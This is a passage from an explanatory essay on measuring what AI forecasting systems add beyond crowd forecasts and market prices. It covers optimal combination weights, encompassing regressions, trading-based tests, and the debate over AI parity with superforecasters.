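In the running example, the AI that works alone has an edge of −0.05, so nobody should use it instead of the crowd forecast. But somebody who has the crowd forecast could still move it part of the way towards the AI's. This improves the score if the AI's disagreements with the crowd tend to point towards the truth, which can happen even when the AI is less accurate overall.

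### The best weight for the AI

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) derives how much weight such an AI deserves. Let d be the AI's forecast minus the crowd's, and let e be the crowd forecast minus the outcome. Somebody who gives the AI a weight of w and the crowd 1 − w has an error of e + wd. Their expected Brier score is

E[(e + wd)²] = E[e²] + 2wE[de] + w²E[d²],

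where E means the average over many questions. The first term is the crowd's own Brier score. The second is negative, and so improves the score, if the AI tends to be above the crowd when the crowd is too low and below it when the crowd is too high. The third is the cost of moving away from the crowd. The total is lowest when w = −E[de]/E[d²], and at that weight the crowd's Brier score falls by E[de]²/E[d²].

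The table applies this to the running example for an event that happens. Events that don't happen are symmetric and give the same averages.

| Whose evidence is right | Chance | Crowd | AI | d | e | de | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.56 | 80% | 70% | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Only the crowd's | 0.24 | 80% | 30% | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Only the AI's | 0.14 | 20% | 70% | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.25 |
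| Neither | 0.06 | 20% | 30% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.08 | 0.01 |

Weighting each row by its probability gives E[de] = −0.0256 and E[d²] = 0.1012. The best weight for the AI is therefore about 0.25, which lowers the Brier score from 0.160 for the crowd alone to about 0.154 for the combined forecast. Most of the improvement comes from the third row, which covers only 14% of cases. The crowd is badly wrong in those cases, and adding the AI moves the forecast closer to the outcome.

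For a copier, d is zero on every question, so it adds nothing at any weight.

The best weight is also related to the AI's edge, which equals −2E[de] − E[d²]. Rearranging gives

best weight = ½ + edge / (2E[d²]).

An AI that is as accurate as the crowd but disagrees with it should get a weight of one half. A less accurate AI should get less, but still more than zero as long as its score is worse than the crowd's by less than the average squared disagreement between their forecasts. In the example, the AI's score is worse by 0.05 and the average squared disagreement is 0.10, so the AI still gets some weight.

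Researchers often check whether AI and human errors are correlated. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a positive correlation on ForecastBench and calls this the difficult case for combining them. But some positive correlation is inevitable, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. In the running example, the errors have a correlation of 0.73 even though the two kinds of evidence are independent given the outcome. The AI helps whenever the correlation is below the square root of the ratio of the crowd's Brier score to the AI's, which here is √(0.16/0.21) = 0.87.

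So an AI can deserve weight in a combined forecast because it is accurate, because its errors differ from the crowd's, or both. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found the same thing when they combined AI models with one another. Grok 4 was unusually valuable in their best combinations because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other leading models.

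The same calculation can show that a market adds nothing. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) mixed prediction market prices on US influenza with the FluSight ensemble, a combined forecast from many influenza models. The best mix gave the market zero weight.

### Testing whether the price already contains the AI's information

A weighted average doesn't use all of the AI's information. In the running example, combining the evidence correctly would lower the Brier score to 0.143, and the average achieves only a bit over a third of that improvement. When the crowd says 80% and the AI says 70% based on separate evidence, both sets of evidence favor the event and the correct combined forecast is about 90%, but any average falls between 70% and 80%.

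Adding log odds avoids this problem. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 80% becomes 1.39 and 70% becomes 0.85. Their sum, 2.23, converts back to 90%. (Simple addition works here because every event started at 50%.)

An encompassing regression lets the data decide how to weight the two forecasts. The analyst fits the formula

log odds of the event = a + b × (log odds of the price) + c × (log odds of the AI forecast)

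to questions that have settled. If c is zero, the AI forecast adds nothing once the price is known, and statisticians say that the price "encompasses" it. In the running example b and c are both 1, and the fitted formula gives the correct combined forecast.

Analysts also compare two regressions, one with the price alone and one with both forecasts, because the coefficient c doesn't measure how much the AI adds. The gain in log-likelihood is the difference between their average log scores. In the running example, the average rises from −0.500 to −0.447, a gain of 0.053 nats. The price-only regression also corrects simple miscalibration in the price, so an AI gets no credit for changes such as making every price a little less extreme.

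This gain is too high in small samples. Adding a second forecast can't worsen a regression's fit to the data used to fit it, even if that forecast is random noise. With N independent questions and a useless forecast, 2N times the gain follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. That distribution has a mean of 1, so the average gain from a useless forecast is 1/(2N), or 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Analysts can subtract this amount, or fit the regression on some questions and score it on others.

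A positive gain shows that the forecast contained something the price didn't. That could be insight, but it could also be news that came out after the price was recorded, or a leaked outcome.

### Two systems that improved the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported an early positive result in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They built a system on GPT-4 that read archived news, and tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, with forecasts as of up to five past dates for each question. The system alone did worse than the crowd (0.179 against 0.149), but a weighted combination of its forecasts and the crowd's scored 0.146. The system's weight in that combination was 0.2, which had worked best on an earlier set of questions.

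If the AI's edge was −0.030 and a weight of 0.2 gained 0.003, the typical disagreement between the AI and the crowd was about 24 percentage points, and the best weight was about 0.23. The weight Halawi and colleagues chose was therefore close to the best, and no weight could have gained more than about 0.003.

The gain was larger when the crowd was unsure. On questions where the crowd forecast was between 30% and 70%, the crowd scored 0.240, the AI scored 0.238, and a plain average of the two forecasts scored 0.233.

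Most of what the system added to the crowd forecast seems to have come from news and extra training. When Halawi and colleagues removed both, GPT-4 scored 0.206 and its combination with the crowd scored 0.150, no better than the crowd alone. Their training method taught the system to stay close to the crowd, which may have limited what it could add. They trained it on its own past forecasts that had beaten the crowd, but discarded any that differed from the crowd by more than 15 points and averaged the rest with the crowd forecast.

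*AIA Forecaster*, from the investment firm Bridgewater, tested its system against busier markets. The 1,610 forecasts mentioned earlier cover 322 markets at five dates each, and every market had at least 5,000 contracts traded. The researchers combined the AI's forecast with the market price, using the nonnegative weights, summing to one, that gave the lowest Brier score. The weights were 0.33 for the AI (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and 0.67 for the market price.

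The market scored 0.111 alone, the AI 0.126, and the combination 0.106. The researchers scored each forecast using weights fitted to all the others, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the gain. With a weight of 0.33 and an edge of −0.015, the formulas above imply a typical disagreement of 21 points and a gain of 0.005, which almost exactly matches the observed gain.

Leaked outcomes are a bigger worry, because they give the AI information that the price lacks. When the researchers tried a different model in the same system, 17% of its news searches leaked outcomes, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and its Brier score of 0.108 beat the market's. They rejected that result. Their main system used o3, and they estimated that only 1.65% of its search results leaked outcomes. When the AI's forecast has a weight of 0.33, a leaked outcome removes about 55% of the market's squared error on that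 question. Leaks would have had to affect at least 8% of the forecasts to produce the whole gain, assuming the market was about as accurate on those questions as on the others.

On the 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the AI instead received the larger weight, 0.87 against 0.14 for the price. The AI alone scored 0.075 and the combination scored 0.079, so the report concludes that the price added nothing to the AI. But the system had the price in its prompt when it scored 0.075, so its forecast had probably used the price already, and adding the price again would not help.

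### Gains in thin markets

Neither of those studies shows which kinds of crowd forecast an AI is most likely to improve. Tiwari and colleagues used a much larger set of 4,974 settled questions from nine sources. Of these, 2,941 came from the markets Polymarket and Manifold, and 1,513 came from forecasting crowds. The other 520 were about economic, weather and similar data, and for these the AI had to improve on a statistical forecast instead of a crowd's.

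The AI forecasts came from four fairly old models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family. The models had no search tool and didn't see the crowd forecast. The researchers generated the forecasts retrospectively, using only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's stated training cutoff.

The program that combined the forecasts worked through the questions in date order and learned only from outcomes already known at each point. It fitted separate weights for each source, but kept them close to the overall weights when a source had few settled questions. About a fifth of the weights were negative, which moved the combined forecast away from a model's forecast.

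The best single model had a Brier score of 0.0946, much worse than the 0.0757 for the existing forecasts after recalibration. Combining everything lowered the score to 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement on the recalibrated forecasts (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The improvement is still about 3.1% if the existing forecasts are recalibrated with the same method as the combination.

The gain varied a great deal between sources.

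| Source | Questions | Existing forecast | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
| INFER, a forecasting platform | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |

The Polymarket gain could easily be zero. On the other three, the interval for the gain excludes zero.

Tiwari and colleagues then sorted the market and crowd questions into four equal groups by participation within each source, measured by trading volume and the number of traders or forecasters. The models' total weight fell from 0.20 in the quietest group to 0.03 in the busiest. In a simpler test with one weight per group, the gain on later questions fell from 0.0020 to 0.00015. This is probably because an AI has less to add when more people participate, but busy and quiet markets also cover different topics.

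It's surprising that models without access to news could improve a crowd forecast. The crowd may misjudge how often some kinds of events happen, such as bills passing or products launching on time, and the models' estimates may be more accurate. Recalibration wouldn't correct these errors, because it adjusts every price of 20% in the same way, whatever the question is about.

As a final check, the researchers used a separate set of 1,173 questions from February 26, 2026 onwards. The gain was similar, at 0.0023, but its interval included zero (−0.0004 to 0.0049), so the main result is still unconfirmed. The researchers estimated that the test needed about 1,800 independent events, and it had 947.

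### Plain models and superforecasters

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* measured the gain in log-likelihood on 25 ForecastBench rounds, from July 2024 to May 2026. It covers 370,972 forecasts on settled market questions, made by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and its successors. Its author, Vaticinus Research, builds forecasting systems, so it has some interest in showing that plain language models aren't enough, but the data are public and it released its code.

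These models evidently added almost nothing. Their average gain before correction was 0.0046 nats, but most of that was small-sample bias. After subtracting 1/(2N), it was 0.0012 nats, a small fraction of the 0.053 that the AI adds in the running example. In a separate check on the first round, which scored each regression on questions it hadn't been fitted to, the gain was −0.001 nats.

The corrected gain also fell by 0.004 nats a year, but this doesn't establish that newer models add less. Models released in 2026 averaged a corrected gain of −0.0024 nats, yet the true gain can't be below zero, because the best regression can always ignore the AI. Recent rounds have only 40 to 100 settled questions, so the corrections there are several times larger than the gains being measured. If the correction is slightly too big for such small samples, newer models will look worse than they are. Still,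 the results show no sign that newer models add more.

The superforecasters did far better than the models in the one round for which ForecastBench has released human forecasts. Karger and colleagues had asked 39 superforecasters for at least 20 forecasts each. Vaticinus used the 23 who had answered at least 20 market questions, and found an average corrected gain of 0.091 nats, about 75 times the models' average. When both groups were scored on the same 56 questions, the superforecasters' gain was 0.084 nats and the models' was −0.003.

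That comparison is probably unfair to the models. Vaticinus probably used the price from ten days before the deadline, and the superforecasters could read the news from those ten days. Most of the models had no search tool, and the others had only basic news. So some of the 0.09 nats probably comes from newer information. The gain may shrink by more than half when measured against the price on the day of the deadline, as the superforecasters' lead in Brier score did.

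With only 56 questions, the size of the human advantage is also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the gap between superforecasters and models runs from 0.004 to 0.177 nats. But it excludes zero, so the test could detect a contribution when there was one.

A few outside entries with search and other tools averaged a gain of 0.0040 nats, more than the plain models. Almost all of that gain disappears without the best of their 13 rounds. Vaticinus suggests, only as a hypothesis, that research adds information but using a larger model doesn't.

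### What happens when the AI sees the price

Tiwari and colleagues also repeated their test with the crowd forecast in the prompt. The models' average distance from the crowd forecast fell from 12.6 to 7.2 percentage points, and their own Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098. But the amount they could add to the crowd fell by 53%, from 0.0015 to 0.0007.

Such a loss means that the models dropped useful disagreements more readily than useless ones, or added new errors when they reacted to the crowd forecast. Moving closer to the crowd doesn't by itself cause a loss. If an AI halves every disagreement, d halves on every question, so the best weight doubles and the gain stays the same.

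Vaticinus found no such loss in 46 matched set-ups from the July 2024 round. The gain in log-likelihood was 0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 with it. Neither figure is corrected for small sample size, and the correction is about 0.002 nats for the 256 questions in that round. Both gains are therefore indistinguishable from zero, so these results can't show whether seeing the price halves the AI's contribution.

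The coefficient on the AI forecast did fall in the Vaticinus data, as the models' weight did in the larger study (from 0.13 to 0.06). Vaticinus attributes the fall to collinearity, meaning that a regression can't reliably separate the contributions of two similar forecasts. That explanation is doubtful. An AI that kept its own information and only moved closer to the price would need a *larger* coefficient, for the same reason that the best weight doubles when d halves. The same effect may therefore have occurred in both studies, but only one had an AI contribution large enough for a loss to show.

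In *ForecastGym*, the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash's forecast and the market price shrank by about half when the model saw the price, but the model rarely copied the price outright. *Forecasting Future Language* deliberately gives the model the price to get a revision of it rather than an independent forecast. Seeing the price improves the AI's own score, so the AI should probably see it if someone will read only the AI's forecast. If they plan to combine the AI's forecast with the market price, there is some reason to ask the AI first and bring in the price afterwards.

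### Why the estimates differ

Three of the four studies that tried combinations found an improvement over the crowd.

| Study | AI's information | AI alone | Crowd | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | Archived news | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| *AIA Forecaster* | Its own searches | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | No search | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| *ForecastGym* | Saved search results | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 |

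The age of the models doesn't explain the pattern. *ForecastGym* used 2026 models and found nothing, while the models in the Tiwari study had training cutoffs in 2023 and 2024. Search doesn't explain it either, since those older models couldn't search.

The choice of markets explains more. ForecastBench favours heavily traded questions, where Tiwari and colleagues found the smallest gains. Their results are in Brier scores and those from Vaticinus are in nats. For small changes, the gain in nats is roughly the Brier gain divided by 2p(1 − p). In the running example this gives 0.0174 / 0.32 = 0.054, close to the exact 0.053. The market and crowd forecasts in the Tiwari study had an average Brier score of about 0.064, a reasonable stand-in for p(1 − p). The gain of 0.00015 in the most heavily traded quarter of markets then converts to about 0.001 nats, the same as the Vaticinus result. The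 gain in the least traded quarter converts to about 0.015 nats.

How the forecasts are combined also matters. Vaticinus tested each model set-up separately and used the same coefficients for all market sources in a round. Tiwari and colleagues combined four models and fitted weights for each source. When they used the same weights for every source, the improvement shrank from 3.35% to 1.91%. A single weight will be too high for Polymarket and too low for INFER.

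Busy markets can't be the whole explanation, because *AIA Forecaster* reported its gain in busy markets. The paper's system did much more research than the plain models, which may have given it information that traders had missed. Leaks may also have contributed. In a live test, which rules out leaks, the system had a Brier score of 0.100 against the market's 0.111. That result is encouraging, but the test covered only 64 markets.

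*ForecastGym* is harder to reconcile with the positive results. It saved search results while the questions were still open, to keep out later news, and removed any that showed the market's price. It tested AI weights of 0.2 and 0.5, and neither improved on the market. Its scores imply that the best weight was about −0.1 for the last forecasts on each question and about zero for all forecasts, so a smaller positive weight would not have helped either. But with 144 settled questions, the standard error of that weight is about 0.2, so the result is compatible with the weight of 0.2 that worked for Halawi and colleagues.

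Two cases in *ForecastGym* show that what an AI can add to the crowd depends on the information it can find. One question asked whether a work's Metascore, an average of critics' reviews, would be above 90. Scores above that level appeared online the day after release, and the models raised their forecasts sharply while the market stayed below 50%. The answer was yes. Another question asked whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. Every search service returned projections of at most 46,000, but the market put the chance at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Traders apparently had sales data that the models couldn't find through search or infer from the published projections.

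### Too noisy to rank single systems

The main weakness of ranking by edge is that it puts forecasters who answered the same questions in the same order as their Brier scores do. A contribution leaderboard would avoid this, and Vaticinus tested whether one would be reliable. It split the questions in each round into random halves and ranked the model set-ups on each half. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.87 for Brier scores, 0.22 for the regression coefficient and 0.09 for the gain in log-likelihood. On the last two measures, a system near the top on one half of the questions could be almost anywhere on the other half.

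Under the chi-squared distribution, the measured gain from a useless forecast has a standard deviation of √2/(2N) nats with N questions, or 0.0028 nats with 250. That is more than twice the models' average gain, so luck largely determines their order. A test would need about 3,900 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.001 nats, but only about 75 for a gain as large as the 0.053 nats in the running example.

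Part of the problem is therefore that current models add so little. If some systems added as much as the AI in the example, a few hundred questions would be enough to distinguish them from systems that add nothing, though not from one another. Until then, the measure is more useful for groups, such as all plain models or all entries with search. Even a group average is less precise than you would expect from the number of forecasts, because the models in a round all answer the same questions.

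### Acting on a positive contribution

A positive contribution is good evidence that an AI has information missing from the crowd forecast, provided the tester recalibrated a current price and fitted the weights on earlier questions. The evidence is strongest in a live test, because no outcome can leak. Someone who already uses that crowd forecast can then expect to improve it by adding the AI's forecast at the fitted weight. The improvements so far are small, at 2% to 5% of the crowd's Brier score, and may not be worth the cost of running the AI.

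The weight applies only to questions and crowds similar to those used to estimate it. A weight of 0.20 learned in quiet markets would be too high in busy ones, where the estimate was 0.03. It could also become too high if traders start using the same AI, because the price would then already reflect the AI's information.

For the company worried about its supplier, a positive contribution is better evidence than a high score that a copier could match, because it shows that the AI finds things out for itself, at least on the questions tested. But a contribution of zero wouldn't show that the AI is useless to the company. An AI that independently gathers the same evidence as the crowd adds nothing to the crowd forecast, but unlike a copier, it could still help with the supplier question, where there is nothing to copy.

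## Trading against the market as a test

An AI with information that isn't reflected in the price should be able to make money from it, so trading seems to be a clean way to separate judgement from copying. An AI that copies its forecast from the current price has no reason to buy any contract, so it earns nothing. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for letting AI models trade with real money. A model that buys a contract at 20 cents and wins has bet correctly on an outcome the crowd thought unlikely. One such win could be luck, but a long run of them would be hard to attribute to luck.

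### From log scores to money

The log score connects a forecast directly to money. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs q, the opposite contract costs 1 − q, and there are no fees. A trader who believes the chance is p spends a share p of their money on the first contract and the rest on the second. If the event happens, every dollar becomes p/q dollars, and the logarithm of their wealth changes by

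ln p − ln q.

If the event doesn't happen, the change is ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q). Either way, it equals the trader's log score minus the market's.

One contract of each kind always pays $1 in total, so the opposite contracts partly cancel. When p is above q, the trader gets the same result by betting a share (p − q)/(1 − q) of their money on the event and keeping the rest in cash. This is the Kelly criterion, which gives the fastest long-run growth if p is the true chance. A copier has p = q, so it bets nothing.

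In the running example, the forecaster that combines both kinds of evidence gains about 0.053 nats per question before costs, so its money typically doubles every 13 questions. The AI that uses only its own evidence loses about 0.11 nats per question, so its money typically halves every six questions.

That AI still has useful evidence and can profit from it by making smaller bets. Shrinking a Kelly bet is equivalent to giving the AI's forecast less weight when combining it with the market price. For example, a quarter of the Kelly bet is the same as a full Kelly bet on a forecast a quarter of the way from the price to the AI's own. The best weight for this AI was about 0.25.

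| Forecaster | Full Kelly bets (nats per question) | Quarter-size bets (nats per question) | $1 on the side that looks underpriced (average profit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines both kinds of evidence | +0.053 | +0.023 | +$0.40 |
| Copies the crowd | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| AI alone | −0.11 | +0.017 | $0 |

The AI working alone always makes less extreme forecasts than the crowd, so it buys the less likely side in every $1 bet. It breaks even because the price is fair.

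Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, work out how much of a profit comes from accuracy. In the Brier version of their rule, a trader buys 2(p − q) contracts, or sells if the number is negative. If x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the profit before costs is

2(p − q)(x − q) = [(q − x)² − (p − x)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's edge on the question, and the last term is the squared gap between the forecast and the price. The AI working alone has an average edge of −0.05 and an average squared gap of 0.10, so it makes about 5 cents a question even though it is less accurate than the crowd. With this rule, an AI has a positive expected profit exactly when it should get a positive weight in a combined forecast. Under Hanson's market scoring rule, a forecaster earns only the edge, because each purchase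 moves the price and the extra cost cancels the squared gap.

### Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, which simulates bets on Kalshi. The results cover 1,367 events that settled before October 11, 2025, 76% of them in sports, with 72,136 separate markets. The researchers gave the same news and market prices to 23 models, some of which were the same model with different settings. For each model, they simulated a $1 bet on the side of each market that was better value according to the model's forecast, assuming the bet did not move the price.

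None of the models broke even. The average amount returned per dollar ranged from 80.5 cents for Llama 4 Scout to 98.2 cents for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best Brier score, 0.184 against 0.187 for the market, but it got back only 94.3 cents.

The market baseline, which always agrees with the price, got back 89.9 cents on the dollar. A trader who simply copied the market would have kept the dollar, but the rule requires a bet on every market. At fair prices those bets would break even on average, so the loss of about 10 cents presumably reflects trading costs built into the prices, or contracts that were too expensive. Nine of the 23 models lost less than this baseline.

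The returns had little to do with accuracy. GPT-4o had the second-best return, 97 cents, although its Brier score of 0.198 was clearly worse than the market's. Yang and colleagues show how this can happen with an example in which the price is 50% and the true chance is 60%. A forecaster who says 45% bets against the event and loses 10 cents a contract on average, while one who says 90% bets on it and gains 10 cents, despite being twice as far from the true chance.

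Luck matters too, because a few wins on unlikely outcomes can dominate the total. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes how o3-mini bet on Toronto's football club at a market price of 11 cents, having given it a 30% chance of winning. Toronto won, and the bet returned nine times the stake. Over the whole benchmark, o3-mini got back 89.7 cents per dollar. A fair $1 bet at 11 cents has a standard deviation of $2.84, so it would take about 25,000 independent bets like that one to have an 80% chance of detecting an average profit of 5 cents per bet. At a price of 50 cents, it would take about 3,100.

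### Other trading tests

Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models could search the web and trade every 15 to 45 minutes, with no more than 15% of an account in one market. They made 2,916 trades and paid real trading costs. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The results mostly reflect how the models traded in weather markets, which made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions.

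The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket between February 9 and March 9. But they traded much less there, which may be the only reason they lost less. The best result, 0%, came from the one model that made no trades.

Profit also depends heavily on the betting rule. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed their Polymarket agent's forecasts under several rules. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Betting $10 on each of 58 contracts lost 10.7%, and scaling the stakes to the gap between the forecast and the price lost 55.5%. The agent's full set of rules dropped 16 contracts, bet a quarter of the Kelly stake on each of the rest, and gained 15.9%, or $131. The heavy loss from betting most where the forecast and the price differed most suggests that the forecasts had little to add to the price. The profit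 could easily be luck, since it came from only 42 trades, some valued before they had settled.

A trading program can also profit without forecasting events. In a backtest on four sets of Kalshi contracts, *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) compared a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, with a rule that uses no news and bets that prices will return towards their recent average. The model lost 2.77% and random trades lost 0.13%. The rule gained 1.67%, almost all of it on bitcoin contracts.

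Gu and colleagues are more optimistic. They had an AI agent trade on Kalshi with real money for a month and describe its return as very encouraging, though preliminary. But a month is a short trial, and one of them works for Kalshi's research arm.

### The founders' claims

People who sell forecasting systems claim much larger profits. According to Astral Codex Ten, Preseen's founder told Alexander that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. Alexander believes both claims but doesn't mention an audit of either.

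The Kalshi claim is at least arithmetically possible. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000, or 10.95 nats. The combined forecaster in the running example would typically need about 210 successive questions to do that, if it could bet as much as it wanted at the quoted prices. Someone betting at fair prices has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of such a gain, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation for any particular account. But many people trade on Kalshi, and winners have more reason than losers to talk about their results at conferences. Without the records, an outsider also can't rule out later deposits or other accounts that lost money.

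The founder said the AI couldn't repeat its profits, because it had already taken the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest. That fits Alexander's explanation that an AI can check hundreds of markets a week for small mistakes, while a person might spend hours on each. If so, the profits owe a lot to diligence. They don't show that the AI would beat a good human forecaster on a question they both studied carefully.

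### What else can produce a profit

A trader with ordinary judgement can still make money by being fast. For example, an AI that reads a court ruling within seconds of its publication can buy before the price moves. That speed doesn't help someone who asks the same AI for a forecast a month before the ruling. By contrast, some models in Prophet Arena beat the market price when events were still far off, but fell behind in the final hours, when traders reacted to news faster than the models did.

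A copier can also profit by using a more accurate price from another market. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185 for four markets on the 2024 US presidential race and 0.219 for PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 a contract. Someone who traded on PredictIt using the other markets' prices would probably have made money without having any opinion about the candidates.

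Traders can also earn money by supplying liquidity, which means standing ready to buy and sell. A trader who offers to buy a contract at 48 cents and sell it at 51 makes 3 cents whenever both offers are accepted. The trader needs to avoid selling to people who know more, but doesn't need a better forecast than the market's.

Risk-taking can look like skill for a long time. Suppose an AI sells contracts at 5 cents on unrelated events that each have a 5% chance. These trades make no profit on average, but there is a 36% chance that none of the first 20 events happens and the AI has a perfect record. Paleka and colleagues describe a bolder gamble, in which a forecaster picks the winner of a 50-50 election and bases every other political forecast on that guess. Half the time the results will be excellent, but even hundreds of bets provide little more evidence of skill than a single bet if they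 all depend on one event.

A trading record can reverse quickly. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6, after 17 days of successful bets on weather and financial markets. Five days later it lost 9% in a single session when several related positions settled against it, and it finished the test down 20%.

A stock trader can profit just by owning shares while prices rise. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that a simple trend-following rule made more than any of the six AI agents it tested, and that the agents earned as much without news headlines. A single run covering a year of trading wasn't enough to distinguish most of the models. FutureSearch claims that its portfolio is market-neutral. If an audit confirmed this, it would rule out rising prices as the explanation for any profit.

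### Thin markets and trading costs

An AI can beat some markets much more easily than others. Crane and Strumpf tested poll-based election models against Kalshi prices, using data that Kalshi supplied. Trading on those models would not have been profitable in the 2024 presidential markets. But in 24 House races, FiveThirtyEight's model had a Brier score of 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241, and trading on it would have been profitable. Those 24 markets drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each, so nobody could have made much from them. The races were also in the same election, so their polls probably shared some errors.

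In busy markets, an AI could improve the crowd forecast slightly and still have no profitable trades because of trading costs. Zhang and colleagues put the usual gap between buying and selling prices at 2 to 5 cents, so a trader pays roughly 1 to 2.5 cents more than the midpoint. In the most heavily traded markets that Tiwari and colleagues studied, adding AI forecasts improved the Brier score by 0.00015, which corresponds to typical corrections of about 1.2 cents (√0.00015 = 0.012). Most corrections of that size wouldn't cover the cost of trading.

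Exchange fees also reduce profit. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), which replays trading strategies on Polymarket, found that a 1% fee made one strategy's median return negative, although its mean return stayed positive, evidently because of a few large wins. Larger orders also cost more per contract, because they use up the cheapest offers and the remainder is filled at higher prices. A simulation that lets an AI buy unlimited contracts at the displayed price will therefore overstate its profit.

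### What an audited profit would support

A convincing audit would cover every deposit and every account the developer had opened, including those that lost money. It would also compare each trade with prices on other exchanges at the same moment. If the system still made a profit after costs over hundreds of unrelated events, that would be strong evidence that it can find mispriced contracts, because copying the current price couldn't produce that result.

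Such a profit still wouldn't show that the system's probabilities are accurate. A trader only needs to be on the right side of the price, as the forecaster who said 90% was, and can skip any market where it has nothing to add. The company worried about its supplier needs a usable probability for one particular question. Nobody trades contracts on that supplier, so the AI has no slow or mistaken price to exploit. The AI's research and judgement might still help, but a trading profit doesn't show how much they contributed to it.

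## Choosing a fair human opponent

Most claims about AI forecasting compare it with people rather than with market prices. In the best-known example, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. How much this result means depends on which people the AI systems were compared with and under what conditions.

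### The parity claim

For each of four AI systems, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi; 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI; and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's system. None is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, so the institute called these systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters.

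A weak test can fail to distinguish two forecasters who really differ. The edges that Dominus calculated in August show roughly how weak the test is on market questions. Cassi's edge was 0.005 higher than the superforecasters', but the standard error of that difference is about 0.012. A system with no true edge over the market price, and results as variable as Cassi's, would still be indistinguishable from the superforecasters about 60% of the time. The institute's overall comparison also uses dataset questions, where the superforecasters have 521 settled results. But the two halves of the benchmark count equally, so the noise from only 57 market questions carries over into the overall score.

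Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. That ranking first appeared on June 29 and is subject to the same uncertainty. AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, a preliminary leaderboard covering only those questions ranked 17 submissions above the superforecasters, and the top three were from the company Torchcast.

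The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its human forecasts dated from 2024, that the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time, and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. The timing was at least plausible. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the ForecastBench trend in October 2025 pointed to parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Superforecasters had expected a longer wait. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a February 2026 survey in which their median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028.

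### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment replied within days. Its business depends on superforecasters being worth paying for, but anyone can check its main objections against the published design of the 2024 round.

For that round, Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and guaranteed each $1,000, plus bonuses for individual accuracy. Each person received 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200 and could answer more. Roughly halfway through the nine-day exercise, the organizers let the superforecasters see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss the questions. Each question had at least three forecasts and an average of eight. The median became the human score.

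The objection about teamwork is therefore only partly right. Good Judgment describes the superforecasters as "working largely alone", which is true of the first half of the exercise but not the second. It also cites randomized trials in which teams beat individuals. A standing team would probably have done somewhat better than 39 people with a few days to discuss up to 200 questions, but nobody has measured by how much.

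Good Judgment is right that the superforecasters did little updating, but ForecastBench also scores only one forecast per question in each round from the AI systems, so it can't show whether humans or AI systems update better. As evidence that superforecasters update well, Good Judgment cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures markets swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. This is a single example, chosen by the company that sells the forecasts. The Metaculus Cup does reward updating, and AI systems took its top two places in September 2026.

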